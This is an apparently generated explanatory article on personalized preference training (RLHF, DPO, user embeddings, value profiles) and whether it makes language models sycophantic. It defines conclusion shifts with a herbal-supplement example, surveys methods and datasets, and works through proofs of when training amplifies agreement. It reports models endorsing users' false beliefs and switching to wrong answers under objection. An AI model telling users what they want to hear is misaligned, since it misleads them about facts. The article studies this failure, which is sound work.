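# Personalized preference training and whether it makes language models change their answers to please users

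## What personalized preference training is, and when an answer has changed in substance

Personalized preference training is a family of methods for adapting a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) to the person using it. It grew out of ordinary preference training, in which developers show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and use many thousands of these choices to adjust the model. Ordinary preference training pools everyone's choices, while the personalized version records who made each choice, or at least what sort of person did, so that the model can learn to answer different people differently.

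Much of this personalization is harmless, such as matching the length of answer each user prefers. But people's choices also reflect their opinions, so a model that learns what each user likes to hear could end up telling a believer one thing and a sceptic another. Testing whether this happens first requires defining when an answer has changed in substance rather than only in wording.

### From a choice between two answers to a trained model

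The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the classic recipe, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. Developers first train a raw text predictor on questions with good replies, so that it answers instead of merely continuing the text. Preference training comes next, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

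First, the model writes two answers, y and y′, to a prompt x, and a rater picks one. The rater doesn't have to write a better answer or explain the choice.

Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks. It gives every answer a score, r(x, y), and a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]))

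When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has about a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

The last step changes the language model itself. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal as maximizing

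average r(x, y) − (1/β) × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's distribution of answers has moved from the old one's. The larger β is, the further training can move the model from its starting point to increase reward. Keeping the model close to its starting point matters because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model trained too hard on its score begins to exploit the reward model's errors. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs of preferred and rejected answers, as *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) summarizes.

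The training objective has no separate term for truth, so truth counts only as far as raters reward it. The data also don't separate manner from content. A rater who chooses the warmer and more agreeable of two answers may have liked the warmth or the agreement, and the data don't show which. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats style, meaning tone and format, as the most compelling way to understand what RLHF does to a model, but it rejects the idea that such training only affects the surface. So there is no technical reason to expect a model trained on people's preferences to change only its style.

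### The average user, and the extra letter

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) sets out at length a recurring complaint that pooled training serves an "average user" who may not exist. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats. The Bradley–Terry formula, fitted to those choices, scores direct answers about 0.4 points higher (the logarithm of 60/40), as if every rater mildly preferred them. If each rater in fact has a strong preference, that difference matches no one's taste. And if β is high enough, nearly everyone gets direct answers, including the 40% who prefer caveats.

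The complaint is also political, because a few thousand raters, most of them English-speaking, Western and educated, supply the choices that shape a model for billions of people. Gârbacea also invokes Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result in social choice theory about the limits of any voting rule, but concedes that its formal conditions do not carry over to reward models. Even without the theorem, averaging the preferences of people who disagree involves choosing whose preferences win.

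Personalized training makes the reward depend on the user, so r(x, y) becomes r(x, y, u), where u represents the user. Depending on the method, u may be a learned list of numbers (a user embedding), recorded facts about the rater such as age or country (rater attributes), or a description of what the person values (a value profile). The Bradley–Terry formula is unchanged, but the difference in reward between two answers can now be positive for one person and negative for another. Developers can aim for a similar result without changing the model's weights by putting a profile or past conversations in its input, which is called in-context personalization.

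The reward r(x, y, u) does not limit which features of an answer may vary with u. Gârbacea sets out rules for developers under which style, format and level of expertise may adapt freely, value-laden topics need safeguards, and factual accuracy must be the same for everyone. A reward model cannot learn these rules from users' choices alone, because a user who keeps choosing answers that confirm a false belief produces the same sort of data as a user who keeps choosing bullet points.

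### Five ways two answers can differ

Researchers usually call the feared outcome sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or deferring to a user when the facts or sound judgment do not warrant it. They define its limits differently. Shapira and colleagues' formal measure covers only cases where the model endorses a false belief that the prompt conveys. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) also include answers with no factual error if siding with the user makes the answer's judgment less independent. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) notes that two researchers changed their term from "sycophancy" to "agreeableness bias" between two drafts of one paper.

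It helps to start with a case. Take a herbal supplement sold for joint pain, and suppose that a few small early trials reported relief, that large later trials found it no better than a placebo, and that it interacts badly with blood thinners. A believer in herbal medicine and a sceptic about all supplements both ask whether it works. Their answers could differ in any of these ways:

| What differs | Answer to the believer | Answer to the sceptic |
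|---|---|---|
| Style | Gentle and free of jargon: large trials found no more relief than from a dummy pill | Brisk and full of figures: large trials found no more relief than from a placebo |
| Selection and emphasis | No better than placebo, with most of the space going to why the early trials looked promising | No better than placebo, with most of the space going to why users sincerely report relief |
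| Advice that fits goals or circumstances | It won't help the pain, and since you take a blood thinner, stop and call your doctor | It won't help the pain, but you take no other medicines, so the interaction is no concern for you |
| An answer openly within the user's values | Trials show no pain relief; if keeping up a herbal tradition matters to you in itself, that is a separate reason to continue | Trials show no pain relief; by your rule of paying only for proven treatments, leave it |
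| Conclusion shift | Yes, it works for many people | No, it doesn't work |

Only the last row contains two incompatible claims about the supplement. The recommendations in the blood-thinner row differ because one user takes a blood thinner, not because the users have different opinions of the supplement, so a sceptic with the same prescription should get the same warning.

Changes in emphasis are harder to judge. An answer to the believer could describe the early trials, omit the later ones, and leave a false belief in place without stating anything false. The constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models discusses a person whose pet died of a preventable illness and who asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude need not claim that nothing could have been done, but it may point out that hindsight brings a clarity that wasn't there at the time. The constitution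 permits this kind of choice about what to stress, but not selective emphasis that creates a false impression. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, likewise treats withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as a lie of omission. The test for the supplement answers is therefore what each reader would believe after reading them. If the believer would think the question is open and the sceptic would think it is closed, the conclusion has changed.

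A model can answer within the user's values as long as it is clear that it is doing so. In Anthropic's example, a model can explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot predicts anything, because the context makes the framework clear and the user can ask about tarot's predictive power separately. Anthropic warns that answering this way about alternative medicine could cause harm. A model can tell a believer in herbalism what herbalists use an ineffective plant for, but if the believer asks whether the plant works, "yes" would be false, because that question is about the plant's actual effects rather than what herbalists believe.

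### Changing only the user

These distinctions suggest a swap test, in which a tester keeps the question and the relevant facts fixed, changes only the user, and checks whether the conclusion changes. If it does, the tester asks whether anything about the user justifies the change. This second step is needed because a changed conclusion alone proves little. The blood-thinner advice also changes if the tester lets the prescription vary, but the prescription is a relevant fact and should have stayed fixed.

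An OpenAI document gives an example in which a user asks the model to score a proof of the Pythagorean theorem by a student named Mike, and then the same proof by a student named Maria. The scores must match. In its discussion of sycophancy, the document applies the same idea to users' opinions. On objective questions, the factual content of the answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question, and the model should not change its stance just to agree. It may acknowledge or sympathize with the user's view.

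Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by defining sycophancy. They call a reply sycophantic only if the user gave a cue (a belief, a preference, a self-image), the reply moved towards it, and the move damaged the reply's epistemic integrity, for example by dropping a needed correction or an important alternative. Warmth, politeness and stylistic adaptation do not count as movement. So far they have tested this definition only in a 48-item annotation pilot, so it is more useful for clarifying the concept than as a proven measure. A careless swap test would count a model as sycophantic when it rightly revises its answer because the user gave good new evidence, but this definition does not. The believer's "it worked for me" is some evidence, but it should hardly change the model's answer when large placebo-controlled trials contradict it.

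The swap test detects only whether an answer depends on the user, so accuracy needs a separate check. A model that wrongly told both users that the supplement works would pass.

A general sycophancy score is a poor substitute because it tends to mix warmth, praise and agreement. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku that ignores the 5-7-5 syllable pattern. The reply OpenAI approves and the one it rejects are both friendly and praise the poem. A grader that counted compliments would score them about the same, even though only the approved reply mentions the syllables.

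Experiments show that personalization affects different kinds of sycophancy differently, so a single combined score would hide the results. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that personalization increased sycophantic language in single replies. In ten-turn debates with a user who kept objecting, models increasingly gave way. Objections that drew heavily on the user's own language and experience made them switch sides significantly more often than generic objections did, but ordinary personalized objections did not. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) separates agreement sycophancy, being too affirmative, from perspective sycophancy, mirroring the user's outlook. It found that memory profiles were associated with more agreement sycophancy, while contexts that revealed more about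 the user increased perspective sycophancy.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) offers a better measure. The researchers first label the user's claim (valid, invalid, unsupported, contested and so on), then place the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. They record a failure, called inappropriate agreement, only when the reply leaves uncorrected a claim that needs correction, so agreeing with a user who is right does not count as one. But each score covers one reply to one user, so the measure is evidence about conclusion shift only when researchers compare the rate of inappropriate agreement across users, or with and without a profile.

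### When the question is about values

The supplement was an easy case because trials could settle it. If the two users instead ask whether abortion should be legal, or whether the rich should pay more tax, and the model sides with each of them, its conclusion has plainly changed. People disagree about whether anything about the users justifies the change, and even about what to call it. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) notes that some researchers call a model's adaptation to the user's politics sycophancy, while others, studying closely related behaviour, call it steerability.

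Those who see personalization as a service start from pluralism. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes a model that presents the whole range of reasonable answers, a model that users can steer faithfully towards a particular perspective, and a model whose answers match the spread of opinion in a population. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) places personalization under the steerable kind, with personalized reward models as one means to it. On this view, the right answer depends partly on the user's values. There is also no neutral default. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models a 70-item political questionnaire and found that, without instructions, all seven scored on the progressive half of the social axis. A model that refused to adapt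 would therefore leave a conservative user with defaults that reflect other people's values.

Critics answer that an adviser who always takes your side is no use when you are wrong, and that people can be wrong about morals and politics too. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots with memory, counts "value-level sycophancy" as a failure, meaning that a chatbot consistently sides with the user in moral or social dilemmas, whatever the context. Shapira and colleagues' general description of sycophancy includes echoing an ideological position on a contestable claim, and they warn of echo chambers. Even Gârbacea, who favors personalization, worries that a system that satisfies people's present values too smoothly would remove the friction that leads them to revise those values.

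The critics' second argument, which seems harder to answer, is that a model often has to guess the user's values. *EVALUESTEER* (2025), a test of whether reward models can follow a user's values, includes an example in which a model must decide which of two answers about abortion a user would prefer. The model picks the answer that stresses the sanctity of life, based on the user's faith at home and traditional views on family roles, though its reasoning also mentions that the user belongs to no active religious organization. Many people with the same faith and family views support legal abortion, and for them this answer would reflect a stereotype instead of their own values.

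Measuring how far a model's answers move does not settle the dispute. Bućan and colleagues collected 63,700 responses under twelve political personas and a baseline. The persona explained roughly 88% to 93% of the variation on the two main axes, while the choice of model explained under 3%. The answers varied so widely partly because the personas were designed to span the political spectrum. The prompts also assigned the beliefs to the model rather than to a user, so the result shows how far models can move when instructed, not how far they drift to please users. The researchers accept that the movement could reflect either real pluralism or learned compliance. As evidence against pure compliance, they report that on the economic axis five of the seven models moved less under the most radical left-wing persona than under the next, milder one, but they consider this only suggestive.

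Anthropic wants Claude to keep its opinions on hot-button issues to itself by default, though it may still discuss the arguments. OpenAI has its models give context and perspectives on most moral questions without taking a stance, except on matters such as slavery or genocide, and it lets users and developers customize the viewpoint. Hints in a user's history can override OpenAI's weakest defaults, such as the one against swearing, but only an explicit instruction can override the default of neutrality, which ranks one level higher. Under these rules, a user may ask for a conservative or a socialist answer, but the model should not infer from old conversations that the user wants one and supply it without being asked.

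That comes close to the difference between the last two rows of the table. "If you hold that life begins at conception, it follows that…" states its premise, so the user can see and reject it. Without the premise, the same conclusion looks like the model's own verdict, and a user with the opposite profile would get the opposite verdict with equal assurance. Some defenders of steerability would accept the second form too, and no experiment can show that they are mistaken. The two camps are much closer on the factual questions within most political questions. The revenue a tax raised last year does not depend on the politics of the person asking, and Gârbacea and *OP-Bench* both rule out changing the answer to suit that person.

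## How models are trained on individual users' preferences

Methods of personalized training differ mainly in how they add information about the user to the reward r(x, y, u). Some developers train a separate model for every user. Others train one shared model and give it a user ID, a user embedding, a few of the user's earlier choices or the answers to a questionnaire. These designs need anywhere from two choices per user to thousands. Nearly all of them fit the same formula, which does not distinguish a user's preference for a style from a preference for certain conclusions.

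### Why the formula cannot tell warmth from agreement

Write σ(z) for the Bradley–Terry function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). When user u chooses answer y over answer y′, training tries to reduce the loss

−log σ(r(x, y, u) − r(x, y′, u))

summed over all recorded choices. Bringing the user into the formula adds no term for tone, for facts or for verdicts.

Suppose a developer offers the believer in herbal medicine a warm "yes, it works" and a brisk "no, it doesn't", she picks the warm yes, and the fitted reward scores it two points higher. Those two points could all be for warmth, all for the yes, or one for each, and the loss would be the same. The difference matters only for a pair she never saw, such as a warm "no" against a brisk "yes". The warm no should lead by two points if she was rewarding warmth, and trail by two if she was rewarding the yes.

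More varied data would settle which it was. A developer could add pairs that match in tone and differ in conclusion. But training would then fit her taste for "yes" just as faithfully as it would have fitted a taste for warmth. To prevent that, the reward would need a restricted form, for example

r(x, y, u) = c(x, y) + s(x, y, u)

where c scores the content identically for everyone and the personal part, s, cannot react to the conclusion. None of the methods below imposes this restriction, although the one based on value profiles does switch personalization off for some questions.

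### A model for each user, or one model with user IDs

The most direct approach is to train a separate reward model on each user's choices alone. Given enough data, such a model can learn anything about the user that those choices reveal, without being influenced by what most other users prefer. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with seven others. One simulated user in the tests agreed with the majority on only 33% of response pairs. For that user, the separate reward model succeeded where a model trained on all users' pooled choices failed.

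When each user has a separate reward model, no other rater's choices can offset that user's errors. Each model also needs a lot of data. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) reports that fitting a reward model typically takes thousands of choices, and that its shared method matched per-user models with about 25 times less data from each user.

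A less resource-intensive design puts the user's ID in front of the prompt and trains one reward model on everyone's choices. The model's only information about a user is what it learns to associate with that ID. Dong and colleagues found that on a dataset whose simulated users disagreed about every pair, the model did not learn the individual preferences, and adding data did not help. An ID is also useless for a new user, because the model was not trained on it.

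### User embeddings trained with the language model

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, replace the bare ID with a user embedding. Their framework, P-RLHF, works as follows:

1. It looks up a short sequence of learned vectors for the user's ID.
2. If the user has supplied a profile, it adds the language model's ordinary encoding of that text.
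3. It places both in front of the encoded prompt, so that the model reads them as if they were extra words.
4. It trains the vectors and the language model together on users' choices.

Each user's vector can be the sum e₀ + oᵢ, where e₀ is shared by all users and oᵢ is an offset for user i. For large populations, it can instead be a weighted mixture of a few cluster vectors, so that one user's data also helps the model learn the preferences of users with similar tastes.

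P-DPO is the version that uses DPO, where the language model's own probabilities imply a reward:

R(x, y, u) = (1/β) × log[π(y | x, u) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model, and a larger β again allows more movement. (Li, Zhou and colleagues write β for what is 1/β here.) R is high when training has made an answer more likely for this user than it was at the start. The P-DPO loss for a choice of y over y′ is

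−α log σ(R(x, y, u) − R(x, y′, u)) − (1 − α) log σ(R(x, y, u₀) − R(x, y′, u₀))

where u₀ stands for an unknown user. Each choice therefore trains the model twice, once under the chooser's ID and once under the generic one. At α = 1 only the individual counts. At α = 0 the ID drops out, leaving ordinary DPO plus any profile text. The main tests on simulated preferences used α = 0.5. The generic embedding gives newcomers a sensible default, and a newcomer who supplies a profile gets some personalization at once.

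Li, Zhou and colleagues suggest that the shared part e₀ can capture what users have in common on matters such as factuality and safety, but the loss doesn't ensure that e₀ favors accurate answers. If a user keeps choosing answers that confirm a false belief, the α term moves that user's offset to make such answers more likely. The other term trains the generic user and restrains the personal offset only indirectly, through the weights they share. If most users hold the false belief, e₀ will also favor answers that confirm it.

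A model trained on a user's consistent preference can take it to an extreme. In one experiment, researchers took ten annotators who had compared summaries of Reddit posts and replaced their choices with simulated ones, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. The trained model gave those three empty summaries, although the training data contained none.

The researchers had predicted this result and consider it a success. If a user always prefers the shorter answer, the Bradley–Terry formula implies an unlimited reward gap in favor of shorter answers, and the shortest possible answer is an empty one. The implied gap is also unlimited if a user always prefers the answer that agrees with them.

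P-DPO can also work with much less data per person. On PRISM, a dataset of real people's conversations, it beat ordinary DPO in 62% to 66% of comparisons, even though ordinary DPO was also given the users' profile texts. The test covered 76 conversation turns from 20 users. GPT-4o judged the answers while playing the part of each user, so the figure measures how well an answer suits a described person, not whether it is correct.

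### Inferring a new user from a few choices

Variational preference learning does without IDs. In Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, an encoder network reads a few of a user's choices and produces a probability distribution q over a hidden variable z, a list of numbers that stands for whatever makes this user's choices differ from other people's. The reward model then scores answers given z. Training maximizes

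average over z of log σ(r(x, y, z) − r(x, y′, z)) − KL(q(z | choices) ‖ p(z))

The log σ term favors values of z that predict further choices by the same person. The KL term keeps z close to a standard distribution p(z) unless the person's choices support moving away from it. A new user answers two to eight survey questions and immediately gets a personal reward function. In tests with simulated users, the method still beat pooled training after the researchers flipped a quarter of those answers.

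Poddar and colleagues built two simulated users from a dataset that scores each answer on several qualities. One user always chose the more helpful answer and the other always chose the more honest one. The researchers kept only the pairs of answers on which the two users disagreed. With Llama 2 as the base, the personalized reward model correctly predicted 76% of choices, and the pooled model 47%. For the user who cared about helpfulness, a correct prediction meant giving the higher reward to the less honest answer. So z can encode a preference about substance as well as style, and the method treats it like any other preference. However, the researchers trained only reward models in the language experiments, so they did not observe a language model changing an answer.

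Reward factorization describes each user by a set of weights instead. Shenfeld and colleagues write the reward as

r(x, y, u) = w₁(u) φ₁(x, y) + … + w_J(u) φ_J(x, y)

The features φ are the same for everyone, and only the weights w differ. The method, which resembles film recommendation, arranges the choices in a grid of users against pairs of answers and looks for a few underlying dimensions that explain most of the grid. About six features were enough on PRISM. A new user's weights can then be fitted by logistic regression from 10 to 20 of the user's answers. The system picks each question whose answer it can least predict, and 15 questions chosen this way were more useful than 40 random ones.

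In a test of this method, 28 volunteers each made 15 choices to set their weights, then compared 15 personalized answers with GPT-4o's usual ones. They preferred the personalized answers 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%). The features came from simulated users who differed in their preferences for traits such as length and formality, so the result mostly shows that people like being able to influence the style of answers.

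Because the weights in factorization are explicit, a developer could look for a feature that tracks agreement with the user and give it the same weight for everyone, which the other designs don't allow. Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label their features and got names like "Informal vs. Formal". But any invertible mixing of the features leaves the predictions exactly the same if the weights are adjusted to undo it, so nothing guarantees that agreement gets a feature of its own. It could just as well be spread across formality and length.

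Sharing features also works only if the training users are varied enough. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) proved that the users' weights must together cover every direction in which a change of reward could alter the best answer. If they do, a simple learner's total loss from recommending second-best answers stays bounded however long it runs. Otherwise, the loss keeps growing for every learner in a broad class. The condition applies to differences of opinion as well as taste, because both can change which answer is best.

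With very few choices per person, the starting point for the weights matters a great deal. Meta-learning trains the starting point itself. In Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), *One Adapts to Any*, the reward is again a weighted sum of shared features, only two of them. For each training user, the method takes one step from the common starting weights w₀, using a small part of that user's choices:

w(u) = w₀ − η × (gradient of the user's loss at w₀)

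where η is the step size. It then checks the adjusted weights on the rest of the user's choices, and changes w₀ and the features so that the next round of adjustments works better. Users whose choices remain hard to predict count for more in this last step. The method doesn't ask why they are hard to predict, so an unusual taste in formatting and a steady preference for false claims both earn extra weight.

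The gains were small. On PRISM, where users had about six conversations each and half of those were used for testing, the method predicted 64.9% of held-out choices, compared with 64.4% for a pooled model. Newer text embeddings raised the method's accuracy to 65.3%. On the Reddit summaries, with 50 choices from each new user, it reached 69.0%, compared with 67.8% for the pooled model. Accuracy was about 38% for the tenth of PRISM users whose choices it predicted worst. That is below the 50% expected from random guessing, though with so few test choices per person, some users' results would be that low by chance.

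Dong and colleagues got a more encouraging result on simulated users, whose tastes differ more sharply. A different meta-learning method, given 30 to 300 choices from a new user, performed nearly as well as a separate model trained on all of that user's data.

### Training on value profiles

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, start from a questionnaire instead of choices between answers. It is based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of 19 basic values, which include security, tradition and achievement. Respondents read 57 short descriptions of people and rate from 1 to 6 how similar each person is to themselves. The profile score p(v) for each value v is the respondent's average rating for that value minus their average rating overall. A negative score means that the value matters less to the respondent than their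 other values do on average.

When a question comes in, a language model labels how relevant each value is to it, with q(v) equal to 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies the two,

s(v) = p(v) × q(v)

and steers the answer towards the two values with the highest products. Suppose someone asks whether to leave a secure job to start a company. Security and independence are fully relevant (1) and achievement partly (0.5). A user who scores 0.8 on security, −0.3 on independence and 0.4 on achievement gets products of 0.8, −0.3 and 0.2, so the answer leans towards security and achievement.

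For each of the 19 values, the researchers trained a LoRA adapter, which is a small set of add-on weights. They used DPO on pairs of answers in which the preferred answer strongly expresses the value and the rejected one does not. The pairs came from 1,501 invented dilemmas, each with two defensible sides. This training uses no user's choices, so a new user supplies 57 ratings and the model needs no further training.

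Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested personalization with 152 real profiles. They correlated each user's ranking of the relevant values with the ranking that an automatic rater found in the answers. The correlation was 0.13 without personalization, and personalizing by age, gender, ethnicity and politics did not raise it. It was 0.29 with the whole profile in the prompt and 0.52 with the adapters plus a prompt naming the chosen values.

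Of these methods, only this system explicitly limits when answers are personalized. If no value is relevant to a question, as with a purely factual one, the system does not change the answer. Everyone should therefore get the same answer to "Does this supplement relieve joint pain?"

But the barrier sorts whole questions and does not separate the claims within an answer. The question "Should I keep taking it, as my grandmother did?" involves tradition, so the tradition adapter acts on the whole reply, including any sentence about the trials. The researchers rated how well answers matched users' values and how coherent the reasoning was, but they did not check whether factual claims stayed the same across profiles.

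The method is meant to change a model's recommendations, since the training pairs differ in which side of a dilemma they take. People disagree about whether tailoring answers to value questions in this way is a service to users or flattery. Poole and Jahanbakhsh themselves warn that advice fitted to a person's values is likely to persuade that person more, and they suggest telling users when a system has tailored its advice.

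### Whose choices the data record

What any of these methods learns depends on how the people, or simulated people, in its data differ from each other.

| Dataset | Who chooses | What the data record about the chooser | How choosers can differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 people from 75 countries, in 8,011 conversations | ID, demographics, self-description, stated preferences | In any way, opinions included |
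| Reddit TL;DR | Human annotators comparing two summaries of a post | ID only | In what they want from a summary |
| P-SOUPS | GPT-4, following a written preference | The written preference | In expertise, informativeness and style, with two opposite settings for each |
| PersonalLLM | Eight existing reward models, or blends of them | Which model or blend | In whatever the reward models score differently |

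Community Alignment, another set of real people's choices, covers five countries.

By design, P-SOUPS comes closest to varying only style. Its simulated users want simpler or more expert answers, shorter or fuller ones, and friendlier or less friendly ones. A method that does well on P-SOUPS has shown that it can learn these preferences, but it has had almost no opportunity to learn which conclusions a user prefers, although a preference for less information can remove a caveat that the reader needed. The Reddit experiment with simulated length preferences is even narrower. PersonalLLM is not limited to style. It simulates users with reward models that score whole answers, so these users may disagree about tone, content or both, and the design does not separate the two.

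PRISM is the dataset in which differences of opinion could matter most, and it includes rater attributes. P-RLHF can use these attributes to make an initial estimate of a person's preferences before they have made any choices, whereas a method given only a user ID has to infer their outlook from those choices.

However, Shenfeld and colleagues point out that PRISM's design prevents different participants from rating answers to the same prompt. When two participants appear to want different things, it may be because they asked about different things. The researchers therefore had language models play users, with 50 simulated judgments per prompt, which makes the data easier to learn from but less clearly about real people.

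Preferences also differ more among simulated users than among real ones. Dong and colleagues found that simulated users disagreed on every pair of responses in P-SOUPS and on 87% of pairs in PersonalLLM, while five people who had each labeled many Reddit examples disagreed on only 49%. The majority vote matched each of these five people 81% to 87% of the time. Simulated users are also perfectly consistent, unlike real people, who change their minds. Personalized methods improved on pooled training most on P-SOUPS and only a little on Reddit, so a large gain on simulated data is weak evidence of a large gain for real users.

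### Ranking answers well and writing them well

Much of this research judges a personalized reward model by its ranking accuracy, meaning how often it scores the user's chosen answer above the rejected one. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested whether that number predicts how well the reward steers a language model. They used reward-guided decoding, which leaves the language model's weights alone. At each step the system considers the likeliest next tokens (words or pieces of words) and picks the token v with the highest value of

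log π(v | text so far) + λ × r(v | text so far, u)

where λ sets how much the user's reward counts against the model's own sense of what comes next. The researchers then checked whether this combined score still put users' chosen answers ahead of the rejected ones.

Methods that ranked pairs more accurately often did not steer the language model better. Kendall's τ measures how closely the orderings of methods by ranking and by steering agree, and is 1 when they match and 0 when they are unrelated. It was between 0.08 and 0.31 on the Reddit summaries, depending on the size of the language model, and between 0.17 and 0.29 on PRISM. A method called LoRE, which also mixes shared reward features, was 83% accurate at ranking Reddit pairs and 81% accurate when steering. Another method, which uses a small network for each user, dropped from 78% to 53%, below the 62% to 65% that the language model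 scored without a reward.

On PRISM, the main pooled reward model was more accurate than every personalized one. On the full test set, it ranked 64.5% of pairs correctly, compared with 62.7% for the best personalized model.

To test how well these methods guide a model in writing new answers, rather than scoring existing ones, Rezk and colleagues built a benchmark from researchers' abstracts and the titles they had given their own papers. The steered model wrote a title, which was scored by its word overlap with the real one. With a 7-billion-parameter language model, the pooled reward and LoRE both scored 46.0, although ranking accuracy was 85% for the pooled reward and 66% for LoRE. At all four model sizes, the correlation between ranking accuracy and word overlap was slightly negative.

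They also showed that such a failure can stay hidden when the pooled reward model is used to evaluate its own guidance. It scored titles written under that guidance above unguided titles 99.9% of the time.

These results come from one steering method and models of at most 7 billion parameters, and fine-tuning a model on each user's reward might work better. Titles are also a narrow test because they leave little room for a user's preferred conclusions to show. Still, the finding limits what anyone can infer from a reward model alone. A reward model may correctly predict that a believer prefers "yes, it works" but fail to make the language model write that answer, while one with mediocre accuracy may succeed. Detecting a shift in conclusions therefore requires a swap test on the answers the language model writes.

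In the same title-writing test, Rezk and colleagues also tried a much simpler method. They retrieved a few of the user's most relevant past choices and put them in the prompt, without a personal reward model. This method did best among the larger models. At 7 billion parameters it scored 48.9, about three points above the best reward-guided method, but at half a billion it did worse than several reward-guided methods. They recommend in-context personalization over the personalized reward models published so far for anyone using a capable model.

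## What the mathematics predicts about agreement with each user

A personalized reward can encode a user's taste for agreement as easily as a taste for short answers, but training on that reward does not necessarily make a language model agree more often. Shapira and colleagues proved when training increases agreement for a single reward shared by all users, and their proof also applies to a separate reward for each user. It predicts that personalization will increase agreement with false beliefs in some situations, make no difference in others, and sometimes reduce it.

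### When training increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues measure sycophancy with prompts that convey a false belief, such as "Why won't doctors admit that this supplement cures joint pain?" They set A(x, y) to 1 if answer y to prompt x endorses the belief and to 0 if it doesn't. The sycophancy score is the average of A over such prompts, so a model that endorses the false belief in 30% of its answers scores 0.3.

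The standard RLHF objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here π₀ is the starting model, and Z(x) is the average of e^(βr) over that model's answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore only changes how often the model gives answers it could already give. At β = 1, if one answer's reward is one point higher than another's, training multiplies its odds against the other by about 2.7.

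Theorem 1 follows in two steps. The trained model's average of A is the starting model's average of A × e^(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the starting model's average of A leaves

change in sycophancy = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z(x)

where Cov is the covariance across the starting model's answers. It is positive if the answers that endorse the belief tend to be the ones with high reward.

Theorem 2 covers light training, where β is small enough that e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr. The change in agreement is then roughly β × Cov(A, r). This has the same sign as the reward gap, which is the average reward of agreeing answers minus the average reward of correcting ones. So if raters' choices have produced a reward that is higher on average for agreeing answers, light training makes the model agree more.

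Heavy training can behave differently, because e^(βr) gives great weight to rare answers with very high rewards. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the direction reverses. Suppose, for example, that every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5% score 3. Agreement has the higher average reward (1 against 0.15). If the starting model agrees half the time, training at β = 1 raises agreement to 58%. At β = 2 agreement drops to 26%, because the few high-scoring corrections now have most of the weight. A few very appealing false answers could likewise become more common than corrections that score better on average.

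The starting model's certainty matters too. If p is the share of its answers that endorse the belief, Theorem 1 becomes

change in sycophancy = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z(x)

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among endorsing answers and m₀ the average among correcting ones. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the model is evenly split and zero when p is 0 or 1. A model that never endorses the belief offers training no endorsing answers to make more frequent, whatever the reward.

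A starting model that is almost certain to correct the user is less protected than one that is completely certain. Suppose agreeing answers score half a point more than corrections. At β = 1, a model that starts out agreeing 50% of the time ends up agreeing 62% of the time, and one that starts at 1% rises to only 1.6%. But at β = 10, the model that starts at 1% reaches 60%.

The formula also treats each prompt separately. A real model uses the same weights for all prompts, so learning to agree with users on questions it is unsure about could also make it agree with them on questions where it was initially certain.

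Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tested how certainty relates to giving way in seven models that had already been through such training. They asked each multiple-choice question 50 or 100 times to see whether the model always gave the same answer. Then, after the model had answered a shorter version of the question, they suggested a different, wrong option and asked whether it wanted to switch. On average, models switched 30% to 40% of the time on questions where their answers had varied, depending on the subject, and 10% to 29% of the time where they had not. The direction fits the formula. The switching on questions where answers had not varied is also compatible with it, because the formula requires certainty on the prompt that contains the user's objection, and these models had shown certainty only on the neutral question. Certainty on a neutral question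 is therefore not enough to keep a model from giving way.

### Where the reward for agreement comes from

Optimization can amplify a reward gap but does not create one. Shapira and colleagues trace the gap to the raters. What matters is how raters choose when one answer agrees with the false belief and the other corrects it. For each such pair, take the odds that raters pick the agreeing answer, and average the logarithms:

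B(x) = average of log[P(agreeing answer wins) / P(correcting answer wins)]

If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, the learned reward favors agreement on average if and only if B is positive (Theorem 4). The proof also shows that the reward gap equals B.

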